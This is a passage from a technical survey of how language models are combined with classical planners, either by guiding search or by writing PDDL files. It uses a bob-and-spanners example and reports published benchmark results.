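VAL rejects the plan because action 6 reuses spanner2, but the plan could no longer succeed after action 4, when bob walked away from the other spanner. A loop that checks only finished plans wastes a whole attempt on each such mistake. The alternative is to build plans one action at a time inside a search, where a program keeps several unfinished plans and can return to an earlier state when one reaches a dead end.

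Breadth-first search needs a successor function and a goal test. The successor function has two jobs, listing the applicable actions and computing the state each one leads to. Most practical planners add a heuristic, which estimates the distance from a state to the goal, and explore the most promising states first. In a classical planner, ordinary code does all of these jobs. A foundation model can take over any of them, and which guarantee the search loses depends on which job the model does. The table assumes that code does the remaining jobs correctly.

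| Job given to the model | What a mistake can do | Guarantee at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing actions | Leave out the only action that leads to the goal | Completeness |
| Predicting the next state | Make an impossible action look applicable, or the reverse | Both |
| Testing for the goal | Accept a plan that misses the goal, or overlook one that reaches it | Both |
| Scoring states, with the worst discarded | Discard every state from which the goal is reachable | Completeness |
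| Scoring states, with none discarded | Slow the search down | Neither |

### Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known design of this kind. Each "thought" is a piece of text that forms one step of a solution, such as an action or, in the Game of 24, an equation.

Given the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes several first equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, and writes down the numbers that remain, here 4, 4 and 10. It then rates each result three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program keeps only the five best. From 4, 4 and 10, the model might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24. After three rounds, the model writes out the best candidate as a single formula.

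With this method, GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, compared with 4% when it reasoned step by step in a single pass. Retrying alone doesn't explain the gain, because GPT-4 solved only 49% when Yao and colleagues gave it 100 separate attempts per game and counted a game as solved if any attempt was right. About 60% of the single-pass attempts had already failed after the first equation, and a search can abandon a bad first equation with little wasted computation. The method did poorly in the comparison by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, however, so the benefit doesn't carry over to every task.

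The method is neither sound nor complete because the model performs nearly every task in it. The model can miscalculate the remaining numbers or fail to propose the one equation that works. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes the proposals as a partial and random expansion of a state, because the model lists only some of the possible next steps and may list different ones if asked again.

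Discarding states also loses solutions. In an experiment with 20 small crosswords, the search filled in one word at a time and backtracked whenever GPT-4 rated a remaining clue as impossible to fill. Some of these ratings were wrong, for example because GPT-4 took the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling. Pruning still helped overall. With it, the search came across the correct solution in seven puzzles, compared with four without it, within the limit of 100 steps. But three of those four were puzzles that the pruned search couldn't solve.

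The same thing can happen in Spanner with a score that looks sensible. Suppose code generates all the states correctly, and a beam search keeps the four best states at each distance from the start. The score is the number of nuts already tightened. Up to distance four there are never more than three new states, so the search keeps them all. At distance five there are five. In four of them, bob has tightened one nut with his only spanner and is stuck. In the fifth, he is at the gate with two unused spanners and has not tightened any nuts. The search discards this state because it has the lowest score, but it is the only one of the five from which bob can reach the goal.

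### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search tries promising actions more often but occasionally returns to the others, so it doesn't have to discard low-scoring states. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents RAP, a version in which one language model both suggests actions and predicts their results. Each round of RAP's search has four phases.

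In the selection phase, the program walks down the tree from the initial state. At each state s it picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of taking action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of visits to the state that a leads to. The weight w sets how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried. Suppose w is 1 and the search has made 20 visits to location1. It walked on 16 times, with an estimated reward of 0.5, and picked up the spanner four times, with an estimated reward of 0.4. Walking on then scores 0.93 and picking up the spanner scores 1.27, so the search tries picking it up next, despite the lower estimated reward.

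The expansion phase adds the states that follow from the end of this path. In the simulation phase, the program continues from there to the goal or a depth limit, choosing the action with the highest immediate reward each time. In Blocksworld, the reward combines the model's probability for the action and the number of goal facts that the new state satisfies. The back-propagation phase uses the rewards collected along the path to update Q for every action on it. When the rounds run out, RAP usually returns the path with the highest reward. Without a separate goal test, this path isn't guaranteed to reach the goal.

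With LLaMA-33B, a small model by current standards, RAP solved 64% of Blocksworld tasks that take two, four or six actions. The same model solved almost none of them when it only reasoned step by step.

RAP offers the model only valid actions, but code computes them from a state the model predicted. In Spanner, the model might fail to mark spanner2 as used after the first nut. The code would then list tightening the second nut with spanner2 as a valid action, and the search would record the six-action plan as a success. Running VAL on the result restores soundness but not completeness, because the model can also wrongly predict that bob no longer has a spanner he is carrying, which removes valid plans from the tree.

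When the rules are known, code can compute the next state, as *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning* (2024) does for Blocksworld. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* instead takes feedback from an external environment. *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning* uses the model to supply initial beliefs about the world and to guide the search.

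Monte Carlo tree search will eventually find any plan within its depth limit if the states are correct and the search can choose from every applicable action. The square-root exploration term for a neglected action keeps growing as visits to its state add up, so the search must eventually return to that action. This guarantee no longer holds if the program offers only a few actions sampled from the model.

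### Why applicable actions are not enough

Many systems prevent invalid actions by giving the model a list to choose from. The list has to depend on the current state. Sharon distinguishes between checking that an action is of a legal kind and checking that it is applicable now. For example, `(tighten_nut gate spanner2 bob nut2)` is always of a legal kind, but it is no longer applicable once spanner2 is used up. A program that filters out inapplicable actions loses no valid plans, because every action in a valid plan is applicable when it is taken.

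On the two-nut task, a program that picks at random among all 40 actions needs about 41 billion attempts on average to produce one of the shortest plans. With the filter, it picks only among applicable actions and needs four attempts on average. At both location1 and location2, it must pick up the spanner instead of walking on, and any other choice it makes still leads to a shortest plan, so it succeeds with probability ½ × ½ = ¼.

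In the other three quarters of its attempts, bob ends up at the gate without enough spanners, although every action was applicable. Walking past a spanner is permitted, and the current state's list of actions doesn't show that it leads to a dead end. With 20 nuts and 20 spanners, each spanner at its own location, random choice would succeed about once in a million attempts. A good model would do far better, but the improvement would come from the model's choices, not from the filter. To be certain an action doesn't lead to a dead end, the system has to look ahead, which in general is as hard as planning itself.

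### Ordering the choices without discarding any

A model can guide a search without losing completeness if the search eventually tries everything. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?*, built SEAL-C on this principle. In each state, it first explores the successors the model suggests, then all the others if those don't lead to a solution. At location1, a bad suggestion would make the search first try moving on without the spanner, but after a few dead ends it would backtrack and pick the spanner up.

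The completeness proof for breadth-first search applies almost unchanged when the model only chooses the order in which states are explored. As long as code generates all the successors and discards only states it has already seen, the search reaches every reachable state. It can also still prove that a task is unsolvable, although the model's advice doesn't help there because the search has to visit every reachable state anyway. If the search stops at the first plan it finds, however, that plan may not be optimal, because a poor ordering can make it longer than necessary.

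SEAL-C, with the small model GPT-4o-mini, solved all the Blocksworld tasks in its test, which took between two and 12 actions. An earlier version, SEAL, also solved every Blocksworld task, but it lacks SEAL-C's guarantee because it lets the model rule out states. The model's advice can greatly shorten the search. Depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before trying another, visited 18,532 states on average, while SEAL visited between 69 and 161, depending on the model. Beam search with the same models solved none of the tasks. Visiting fewer states may not save time, however, because each piece of advice requires a call to a large model, and ordinary code can go through thousands of Blocksworld states very quickly.

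Getting advice from the model can take less compute if it needs no separate call. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) defines a thought's probability as the product of its tokens' probabilities, which the model already computes when it writes the thought.

Skipping states already seen is harder when a state is just text. In Tree of Thoughts, a state is the whole sequence of thoughts so far, so two routes to the same situation count as different states. Suppose bob is at the gate with ten spanners and ten loose nuts. He can tighten them all in about 13 trillion ways, but only 184,756 different situations can arise. A program that tracks the facts needs to explore each situation only once, as Sharon points out in general terms. In a domain where actions can be undone, a program that tracks only text can also revisit the same situations forever and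 so never report that no plan exists.

### Experiments with a real simulator

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether working step by step with a correct simulator improves on writing whole plans, using 102 Blocksworld tasks from the planning competition. The simulator lets a language model list the applicable actions, take one, see the resulting state, start again from the beginning and validate a complete plan. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and cheap. For comparison, the same model wrote complete plans, and a validator checked each one. After a failure, the model started afresh with no feedback. Every method had 180 seconds per task.

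| Method | Tasks solved, of 102 | Gave up early | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 87 | 0 | – |
| Whole plans, with retries | 65 | 0 | 44,705 |
| Step by step in the simulator | 68 | 6 | 254,796 |

Using the simulator produced three more solutions and took about 14 million more tokens. Göbel and colleagues ran each method only once per task, so a difference of three could easily be due to chance. On one group of ten hard tasks, the step-by-step method solved two and the whole-plan method solved five.

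Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the feedback. The simulator shows whether an action was applicable, but not whether it brought the goal any closer. An action that takes bob past the spanner would pass this check. They argue that programming agents get more useful feedback because a failed test points to a specific fault. This explanation is plausible but untested, and they suggest testing it by adding a distance estimate to the feedback. The many small calls may also have limited the gain by leaving less time for fresh attempts.

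In all six early exits, the model labeled the task unsolvable and stopped. The whole-plan method found valid plans for four of these tasks, including one that Fast Downward couldn't solve in time. The model had access to a correct successor function and a validator, which are all that breadth-first search needs. But no program tracked which states were still untried, so the search wasn't complete and the "unsolvable" label didn't establish that no plan existed.

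Fast Downward has an advantage in this test because simulating a Blocksworld action takes almost no time. For a robot, finding out what an action does may require a slow physics simulation. In *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore counted simulator queries and allowed at most 20 per task, on 600 Blocksworld tasks from PlanBench.

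A model can be used in planning in several ways. Tree of Interaction adds a real simulator to Tree of Thoughts. The model proposes actions and rates states, and the search runs breadth-first or depth-first. In ReAct, the model takes one action at a time and receives the result. Boomerang is closer to a generate-and-check loop, because the model writes a whole plan, receives the first error and writes a new plan from the start.

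| Method | Solved | Simulator queries | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boomerang | 78% | 12.2 | 5.7 | 38,236 |
| Best classical planner | 63% | 14.7 | – | – |
| ReAct | 52% | 13.1 | 13.7 | 51,263 |
| Tree of Interaction, depth-first | 37% | 16.9 | 28.3 | 23,454 |
| Tree of Interaction, breadth-first | 29% | 18.0 | 39.6 | 32,163 |

The tree searches did worst, although they called the model most often. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues explain that the model rated each state without seeing what the search had already tried. A wrong rating could also send the depth-first version down a dead end. ReAct sometimes picked up and put down the same block endlessly. Boomerang escaped such dead ends and loops because it started each new plan from the initial state and took account of earlier errors. In Logistics, it solved 82% of 100 tasks within the limit, compared with 4% for the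 depth-first tree search and 5% for the classical planner.

These results depend heavily on the limit of 20 queries. Without that limit, Fast Downward solves such tasks in a fraction of a second. The results therefore support using whole plans from a model when simulation takes a lot of time or compute, and a classical planner when it takes little.

### Asking the model only for elementary judgments

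The model's role can be reduced further to answering yes-or-no questions inside an ordinary algorithm. In *Verbalized Algorithms*, Lall, Farrell and colleagues (2025) propose this for tasks such as sorting customer complaints by urgency. A standard sorting algorithm chooses which two complaints to compare, and the model only answers which is more urgent. If every answer is correct, the algorithm's guarantees still hold.

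If some of the model's answers are wrong, the choice of algorithm matters a lot. Suppose the task is to find the largest of 1,000 numbers, and the model gets each comparison right 99% of the time, independently of the others. A program that goes through the list, keeping whichever number the model judges larger, returns the right one only about 10% of the time, because the model typically has to get hundreds of comparisons involving the true maximum right. A knockout tournament makes the same number of comparisons, 999, but at most ten involve the true maximum, so it returns the right number at least 90% of the time. In experiments by Lall and colleagues with 1,000 numbers, the tournament was nearly always right, while asking the model for the maximum directly often gave a wrong answer.

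Some algorithms have guarantees that hold even when answers are unreliable. KwickSort, for example, tolerates contradictory answers, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. The expected number of pairs it orders against the answers is at most three times the minimum possible. Lall and colleagues also ask each question twice, swapping the two items the second time, and average the results, which reduces the model's bias towards whichever item comes first.

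A suitable question for the foundation model is which of two states looks closer to the goal. The search can use the answers to order its queue, where mistakes only slow it down. Asking "Is this spanner still usable?" is much riskier, because a single wrong "yes" can put an invalid action into the plan. If the task model already contains the answer, code should look it up. The foundation model can also write the successor function once as code instead of answering such questions in every state, but that is a different design with its own risks.

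### Training a model to search

Reasoning models already do something like search in their written reasoning. Lin and colleagues saw DeepSeek-R1 try one answer after another in the Game of 24 until it found one that worked. Several groups have also trained models on the steps of a search or on the output of a validator.

Searchformer, which Futuhi and Sturtevant discuss as a forerunner of their own system, learned from records of A* searches to write out such a search as text, including the states it explores. A* is a classical search algorithm that always continues with the state that has the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. The text grows throughout the search, and performance fell as the tasks became more complex.

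In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) used VAL to train a model. In the first phase of their method, PDDL-INSTRUCT, the model learns from valid and invalid plans with explanations of why each action works or fails. In the second, it writes its own plans, including the state before and after every action. VAL checks each step, and the training uses the results to improve first the reasoning and then the final plans. This repeats up to 15 times. The model gets no feedback at test time. The table shows the share of 100 test tasks per domain that Llama-3-8B solved.

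| Domain | Before training | Trained with "valid" or "invalid" | Trained with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28% | 89% | 94% |
| Logistics | 11% | 72% | 79% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 1% | 49% | 64% |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the method improves planning in general, but the evidence for this is weak because two of the three domains are the same puzzle with different names. They also note that the model falls short of 100% and suggest combining it with an external verifier. The verifier would make the generate-and-check loop sound, and training would reduce the number of attempts it needs. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the loop needs 100 attempts on average, but with 64% it needs fewer than two, assuming independent attempts.

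### Chain of Computation

The most reliable trained system in this group is Futuhi and Sturtevant's Chain of Computation. It runs a small transformer in a loop with an external memory of numbered text blocks. At each step, the model reads one block, which contains an instruction and everything needed to carry it out. It then writes new instructions into new blocks, outputs any actions for the plan, and gives the number of the block to read next. When it outputs −1, the loop stops and collects the actions. The model never has to find the current state in a long text, because the block contains it.

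For Blocksworld, the training data follow a simple strategy of putting every block on the table first. In the Pancake puzzle, where a stack of pancakes must be sorted by flipping part of it from the top, the strategy is to flip the largest unsorted pancake to the top, then flip it down into its place. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained the model from scratch on 500 random tasks for each size from five to 40 and tested it on 50 new ones per size. It solved all of them in both puzzles. They also tested all 40,320 possible stacks of eight pancakes and counted one failure, a valid plan that needlessly flipped the top pancake twice when the stack was already sorted. When the blocks could start in several towers instead of one, the system failed on two of 1,800 tasks.

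These results depend on the training data. With only five training tasks per size, success at 40 blocks fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Futuhi and Sturtevant found that success fell from 92% when they withheld 5% of the individual steps from training to 41% when they withheld half. Most failures came from arithmetic, when the model had to compute the number of the next block and the calculation involved numbers it hadn't seen. When they handled the arithmetic separately, success rose to 100%. They also reached 100% on puzzles of up to 20 discs, the largest of which takes more than a million moves, by replacing the numbered blocks with a stack, so that the model only ever read the top instruction.

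A perfect score on 1,800 Blocksworld tasks supports a success rate of at least 99.8% on similar tasks, with 95% confidence. For any single size, with 50 tasks, the bound is only 94.2%, and for 41 blocks there is no bound. The strategy works for any number of blocks, and a short program that follows it would come with a proof. That proof wouldn't cover the trained model, which has learned to imitate the program.

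Futuhi and Sturtevant also trained the model to carry out depth-first search, a general method rather than a strategy for one puzzle. The mazes had no loops, so the search didn't need to remember where it had been. The model succeeded in 449 of 450 searches. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model about 778 times as large, completed none in the same role.

Ordinary depth-first search is sound and complete in such mazes because it lists exactly the open neighbours of every square. If the model leaves one out, the search can miss the only route, and if it adds one behind a wall, the route it returns can be invalid. In the largest mazes, the model generated about 36,000 positions over 150 searches, and one search failed. One failure is too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but if fatal errors occurred at random about once every 36,000 positions, a single search through that many positions would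 succeed about 37% of the time. A validator could reject a route that goes through a wall, but it couldn't restore a branch the model had left out.

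## Having the model write the planning problem and a planner solve it

A language model that carries out a search can omit the one branch that leads to the goal. A classical planner doesn't omit it, but it needs the task in PDDL, which few people can write. Language models can write PDDL, so another design has the model describe the task and leaves the search to the planner.

### The LLM+P pipeline

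*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version of this design. An expert writes the domain file once. For each new task, the language model gets the user's description in English and an example that pairs a similar description with its problem file. It then writes a new problem file in the same style. The planner reads both files and searches for a plan, and the language model translates the result into English.

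For the Spanner task with two nuts, the main part of the problem file could look like this:

```
(:objects bob - man  spanner1 spanner2 - spanner
          nut1 nut2 - nut
          shed location1 location2 gate - location)
(:init (at bob shed)
       (at spanner2 location1) (at spanner1 location2)
       (useable spanner1) (useable spanner2)
       (at nut1 gate) (at nut2 gate)
       (loose nut1) (loose nut2)
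       (link shed location1) (link location1 location2)
       (link location2 gate))
(:goal (and (tightened nut1) (tightened nut2)))
```

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven domains, with Fast Downward as the planner and a limit of 200 seconds. The table shows how often each method produced a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest.

| Domain | GPT-4 writes the plan | GPT-4 writes the problem file |
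|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Grippers | 50% | 100% |
| Storage | 25% | 85% |
| Barman | 0% | 100% |
| Tyreworld | 15% | 90% |
| Termes | 0% | 20% |
| Floortile | 0% | 0% |

Without the example in the prompt, the pipeline solved none of the 140 tasks. In one problem file written without the example, GPT-4 used a predicate `empty` that the domain didn't have, and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table. With the example, most failures came from mistakes in the problem file, such as missing initial facts. In Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles, GPT-4 left out connections between tiles, which made the tasks unsolvable.

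The last step can introduce errors too, because a model that rewords a seven-action plan might drop an action or swap two spanners. Using a fixed sentence template for each kind of action, such as "walk from X to Y", avoids this risk.

### Perfect plans for the wrong task

A sound and complete planner's guarantees apply to the task as the model wrote it, but nothing in the pipeline ensures that this is the task the user meant.

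Suppose the model also writes the domain file and leaves the effect `(not (useable ?tool))` out of `tighten_nut`. Spanners then never wear out. The six-action plan in which bob uses spanner2 twice becomes valid, and VAL accepts it if given the same file. An optimal planner will return a plan of this kind, because the correct plan takes seven actions. On the task with three nuts, the planner finds a plan although none exists in reality.

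Now suppose the model includes the wear but wrongly adds a precondition to `pickup_spanner` that bob's hands must be empty. Bob can then bring only one spanner to the gate, and he can't go back for the other. The planner searches every reachable state and correctly reports that the file has no plan. It could also supply an unsolvability certificate, and a verified checker would confirm it. The user would conclude that the job is impossible, although it can be done in seven actions.

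In STRIPS, leaving out a precondition, a delete effect or part of the goal can only add plans, and so can including a false initial fact. These errors make the file too permissive, so the planner may return a plan that fails in reality. Inventing a precondition or leaving out a true initial fact can only remove plans. The planner may then miss a plan that exists because the file is too strict, but if the file has no other kind of error, any plan the planner returns is valid.

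Both kinds of error can occur even when an expert has written the domain file. If the model omits `(tightened nut2)` from the goal, the planner returns a five-action plan that leaves a nut loose. If it omits the link from location2 to the gate, the planner finds no plan. The expert's domain file does rule out errors about what actions do, which would otherwise affect every task in the domain.

### How to test whether a file has the right meaning

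*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often generated problem files describe the intended task. Two files can describe the same task but use different object names, list the facts in a different order, or state the goal in different ways, so comparing the text with a reference file isn't enough. In Spanner, for example, adding `(at nut1 gate)` to the goal doesn't change the task, because nuts never move.

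Their algorithm assumes that both files use the same domain, and compares them in three steps:

1. It turns the initial state and the goal of each file into graphs. Every object and every fact becomes a node, and labelled edges connect each fact to its objects.
2. It completes each goal by adding every fact that is true in all reachable goal states. In Spanner, this step would add `(at nut1 gate)` to a goal that doesn't mention it.
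3. It joins the two graphs of each file, then looks for a one-to-one matching between the objects of the two files that makes the joined graphs identical.

If the request is for a tower of any three blocks, the algorithm compares the initial states and the goals separately, so the choice of blocks doesn't matter. Zuo and colleagues proved that the algorithm reports a match exactly when the two tasks are equivalent. The second step is the hard one, because checking whether a fact holds in every reachable goal state is generally as hard as planning, so they wrote special procedures for three simple domains: Blocksworld, a simplified Floortile, and Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms.

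When GPT-4o wrote problem files without examples, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct according to the equivalence test. About three quarters of the files that a planner could solve were therefore incorrect.

The results show that a planner's success is weak evidence that a file has the right meaning, but they don't mean that three quarters of the plans would have failed. A file can be wrong in some detail and still lead to a valid plan. The models also kept adding object types, which the Blocksworld and Gripper files in the test don't use, probably because they had seen other versions of these domains in training. Accuracy was much higher when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types.

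### Writing the domain file too

Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) surveyed about 80 papers in *LLMs as Planning Modelers* and concluded that constructing a domain is harder than specifying a single task. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) asked models to write both the domain and task files. They used VAL to check each resulting plan against the original files, which the models hadn't seen.

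On 100 Blocksworld tasks, GPT-4o wrote 64 solvable pairs of PDDL files, and 60 of the 64 resulting plans were correct. When it wrote plans directly, 33 were correct. On Mystery Blocksworld, the pipeline solved 70 tasks and direct planning solved none. But the reasoning model o3-mini, already a strong planner on Blocksworld, gained nothing there from writing PDDL, and nearly every model failed on Barman, a more complex domain about mixing cocktails.

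In this test, 94% of the solvable files led to a correct plan, whereas only 26% of the solvable files in Planetarium passed. One reason is that Huang and Zhang tested the plan, which can be valid even if the file isn't equivalent to the reference. Another may be that a model that writes both files can use types consistently across them.

The descriptions in these tests also listed every precondition and effect, almost like PDDL in English. When Huang and Zhang made the wording more natural, performance fell. People leave out what they consider obvious, for example that a hand holding a block is no longer empty. A model can often fill in such gaps from common sense, but by common sense a spanner can be used more than once. If the user doesn't mention that it wears out after one use, even a careful translation of the request will leave this out.

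PDDLCoder (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) has to work out the preconditions and effects of the actions itself. It gets the names of the actions, the objects, the initial state and the goal, plus a short description of the domain. A language model agent has up to 50 steps to edit the PDDL files, check their syntax, run Fast Downward and request a review of the plan. Another language model call reviews the plan. It is given the English description and the plan but not the PDDL files, so the way the files are written can't influence the review.

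The review can find errors that the planner can't. In a domain where a robot sorts rings on pegs, models often wrote files that let the robot take a ring from under another. The planner used this impossible move, but the reviewer could point it out because recognizing it only requires knowing what rings and pegs are.

Laule and colleagues ran PDDLCoder's final plans in simulators that it couldn't access while writing the PDDL files. It solved 89.6% of 106 tasks in four domains, compared with 74.5% for the best direct planning method. Their adaptations of earlier PDDL-writing systems solved at most 45.3%, so using a planner doesn't help if the files are bad enough.

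### Results for newer models

Accuracy is now much higher when the domain file is given and the request is clear. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on informal goals written by video game testers. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Even the best model therefore got one goal in 25 wrong, and if a wrong goal is reachable, the planner returns a plan for it without warning.

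In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste tested how well models write complete problem files for 2,550 tasks in Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers. The files differed from the reference in 7.1% of cases for Qwen 3.5 122B and 5.5% for GPT-OSS 120B, and the error rates rose with task size. The task descriptions followed fixed templates, so these results are for clear requests.

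How much the planner helps depends on how well the model plans alone. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write both files and revise them up to a fixed limit, using messages from the planner and a validator. The table compares this system with the same model answering directly.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | With planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | With planner |
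|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Disguised Logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results in the first four rows but barely changed those of Gemini 3 Flash, which had little room to improve. Small differences in the table aren't meaningful, because GPT-5-mini judged whether the answers were correct, and its scores for one task differed by 12 points when it judged the same results three times.

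*SokoBench* shows that a model can fail at the translation even when the task needs hardly any planning. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) used a version of Sokoban in which each map is a straight corridor, up to 100 squares long, with the player at one end, the goal at the other, and one box between them. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction. GPT-5-mini read a text drawing of the corridor and wrote the problem file to go with an expert's domain file, and a planner solved the result.

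Syntax errors occurred only seven times in 320 runs. The other main cause of failure was a well-formed file that described the wrong map. The plans often moved the player in the right direction but not far enough, which Monti and colleagues attribute to miscounting the squares. If the file describes a 60-square corridor as 59 squares long, the planner finds a correct plan for 59 squares. The models also lost track of the length without the planner, so adding the planner improved the results only modestly.

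La Malfa and colleagues repeated the test on corridors of 90 to 100 squares. With their system, GPT-5's success rate rose from 34% to 40%, but Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 78% to 20%. For a map like this, a short conventional program would be a better way to count the squares and write that part of the file.

The pipeline also doesn't always scale to larger tasks as promised, according to *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026). The planner may handle these tasks easily, but the model still has to write a longer file.

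### What each check can detect

Most systems add checks that find errors in the files before the user sees a plan. The table shows what these checks can detect. Its example of a strict file omits the link to the gate, and its example of a permissive file omits wear.

| Check | Syntax errors and undeclared objects | Missing link to the gate | Missing wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser and type checker | Yes | No | No |
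| Planner's error messages | Yes | Yes, because no plan is left | No |
| Typed interface | Yes, during writing | No | No |
| Several candidate files | No | If the candidates differ | If the candidates differ |
| Trials in a simulator | – | If a trial uses the link | If a trial reuses a spanner |
| Human review | Yes | If the reader notices | If the reader notices |

**Planner messages.** Besides reporting that the planner failed, PDDLCoder gives its agent the number of reachable facts and the number of actions whose preconditions can never hold. If the link to the gate is missing, for example, this information shows that bob can never tighten a nut, which narrows down the error.

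In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such feedback. They fine-tuned small models on pairs of descriptions and problem files, then let the models revise each file for up to five rounds. The table shows how many of the files that parsed were solvable.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with feedback |
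|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

Training helped three of the four models far more than feedback did. Training made GPT-OSS 20B worse, and feedback only made up for the loss.

The loop also has a risk that this test couldn't reveal because all the tasks were solvable. If a model has described the three-nut task correctly, the planner reports that there is no plan. A loop that treats this as an error will have the model change the file until a plan appears, and the easiest change is to drop the wear. Saraiva and Kirste avoid this by treating a proof of unsolvability as a final answer, but their system then also accepts a "no plan" result caused by a missing link.

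In Saraiva and Kirste's system, the model defines the planning problem through a typed interface instead of writing PDDL text. It calls functions that declare an object, an initial fact or a goal, and a planning library stores the result. The library rejects a call that uses an undeclared object, an unknown type or the wrong number of arguments, and the model can undo a single declaration without rewriting the rest.

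On the same 2,550 tasks, the error rate fell from 7.1% to 0.24% for Qwen and from 5.5% to 0.59% for GPT-OSS. Only 2 of Qwen's plans and 12 of GPT-OSS's were invalid. The library rejected 1,612 of 92,845 calls, and 43% of those would have made the task description wrong.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the interface matters most. The models that wrote PDDL directly got no such checks while writing, so the comparison changed both the format and the feedback. Building the task in small steps may not be necessary, because runs in which a model declared a whole task in a single call were still 99.5% accurate. The interface also can't detect a well-typed fact that is false, so the library would accept a link from the gate back to the shed if the model declared one.

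Tantakoun and colleagues describe a system in which several language models write candidate actions, and another network scores how closely each candidate matches the original description. The score is only an estimate. A stricter test, for candidates that share the same names, is to accept only plans that are valid in all of them. If at least one candidate is correct, such a plan is also valid in reality. Suppose one candidate includes the spanner's wear and another doesn't. The six-action plan fails in the first and passes in the second, so the system can ask the user whether a spanner works more than once.

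Candidates based on the same incomplete description will tend to have the same gap. If three candidates each had a 10% chance of being too permissive, all three would therefore probably be too permissive more often than the 1 in 1,000 tasks expected if their errors were independent. Requiring agreement also loses completeness, since one candidate with an invented precondition can block every plan.

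**Trials in a simulator.** If a simulator follows the real rules, a program can use it to test the file. To find permissive errors, the program runs random actions that the file allows. With the file without wear, a random run on the two-nut task reuses a spanner with probability 5/8. Half the time, Bob arrives with just one spanner and must reuse it. A quarter of the time, he arrives with both, and in half of those cases he picks the same one twice. Ten runs would almost certainly find the error.

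To find errors that make the file too strict, the program has to check whether the file allows action sequences that work in the simulator. If the file limits bob to one spanner, every sequence it allows also works in the simulator, so running those sequences there doesn't reveal the error. But bob picks up both spanners in a quarter of random simulator runs, which the file forbids.

Even when a system detects that a PDDL file is wrong, the model may not be able to correct it. Exploration Walk, an earlier system that La Malfa and colleagues describe, uses the results of random action sequences to improve the PDDL. With GPT-4o, it solved no tasks in Floortile or in Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches for children. La Malfa and colleagues' own system, using the same model, solved 43.7% of the Floortile tasks but none in Childsnack.

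A reviewer who knows the domain can detect any of these errors but may overlook them, especially omissions. It may be easier to notice that bob uses spanner2 twice in a plan than to notice that a line is missing from a file.

Replacing the person with a language model is less reliable. Saraiva and Kirste made the model check its own work before calling the planner, and this turned a wrong task description into a correct one in only 2.7% of runs. (Most descriptions were already correct, so there was little to repair.)

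Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, combined a parser, a type checker, a planner, VAL and a language model as critic. The system accepted a problem file only if it passed every check, but the share of files it accepted could be much higher than the share that matched the reference. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern, especially on tasks with durations or numerical quantities. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because in many domains Rosa and colleagues could compare only the listed facts, not their full meaning.

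### Travel plans and constraint solvers

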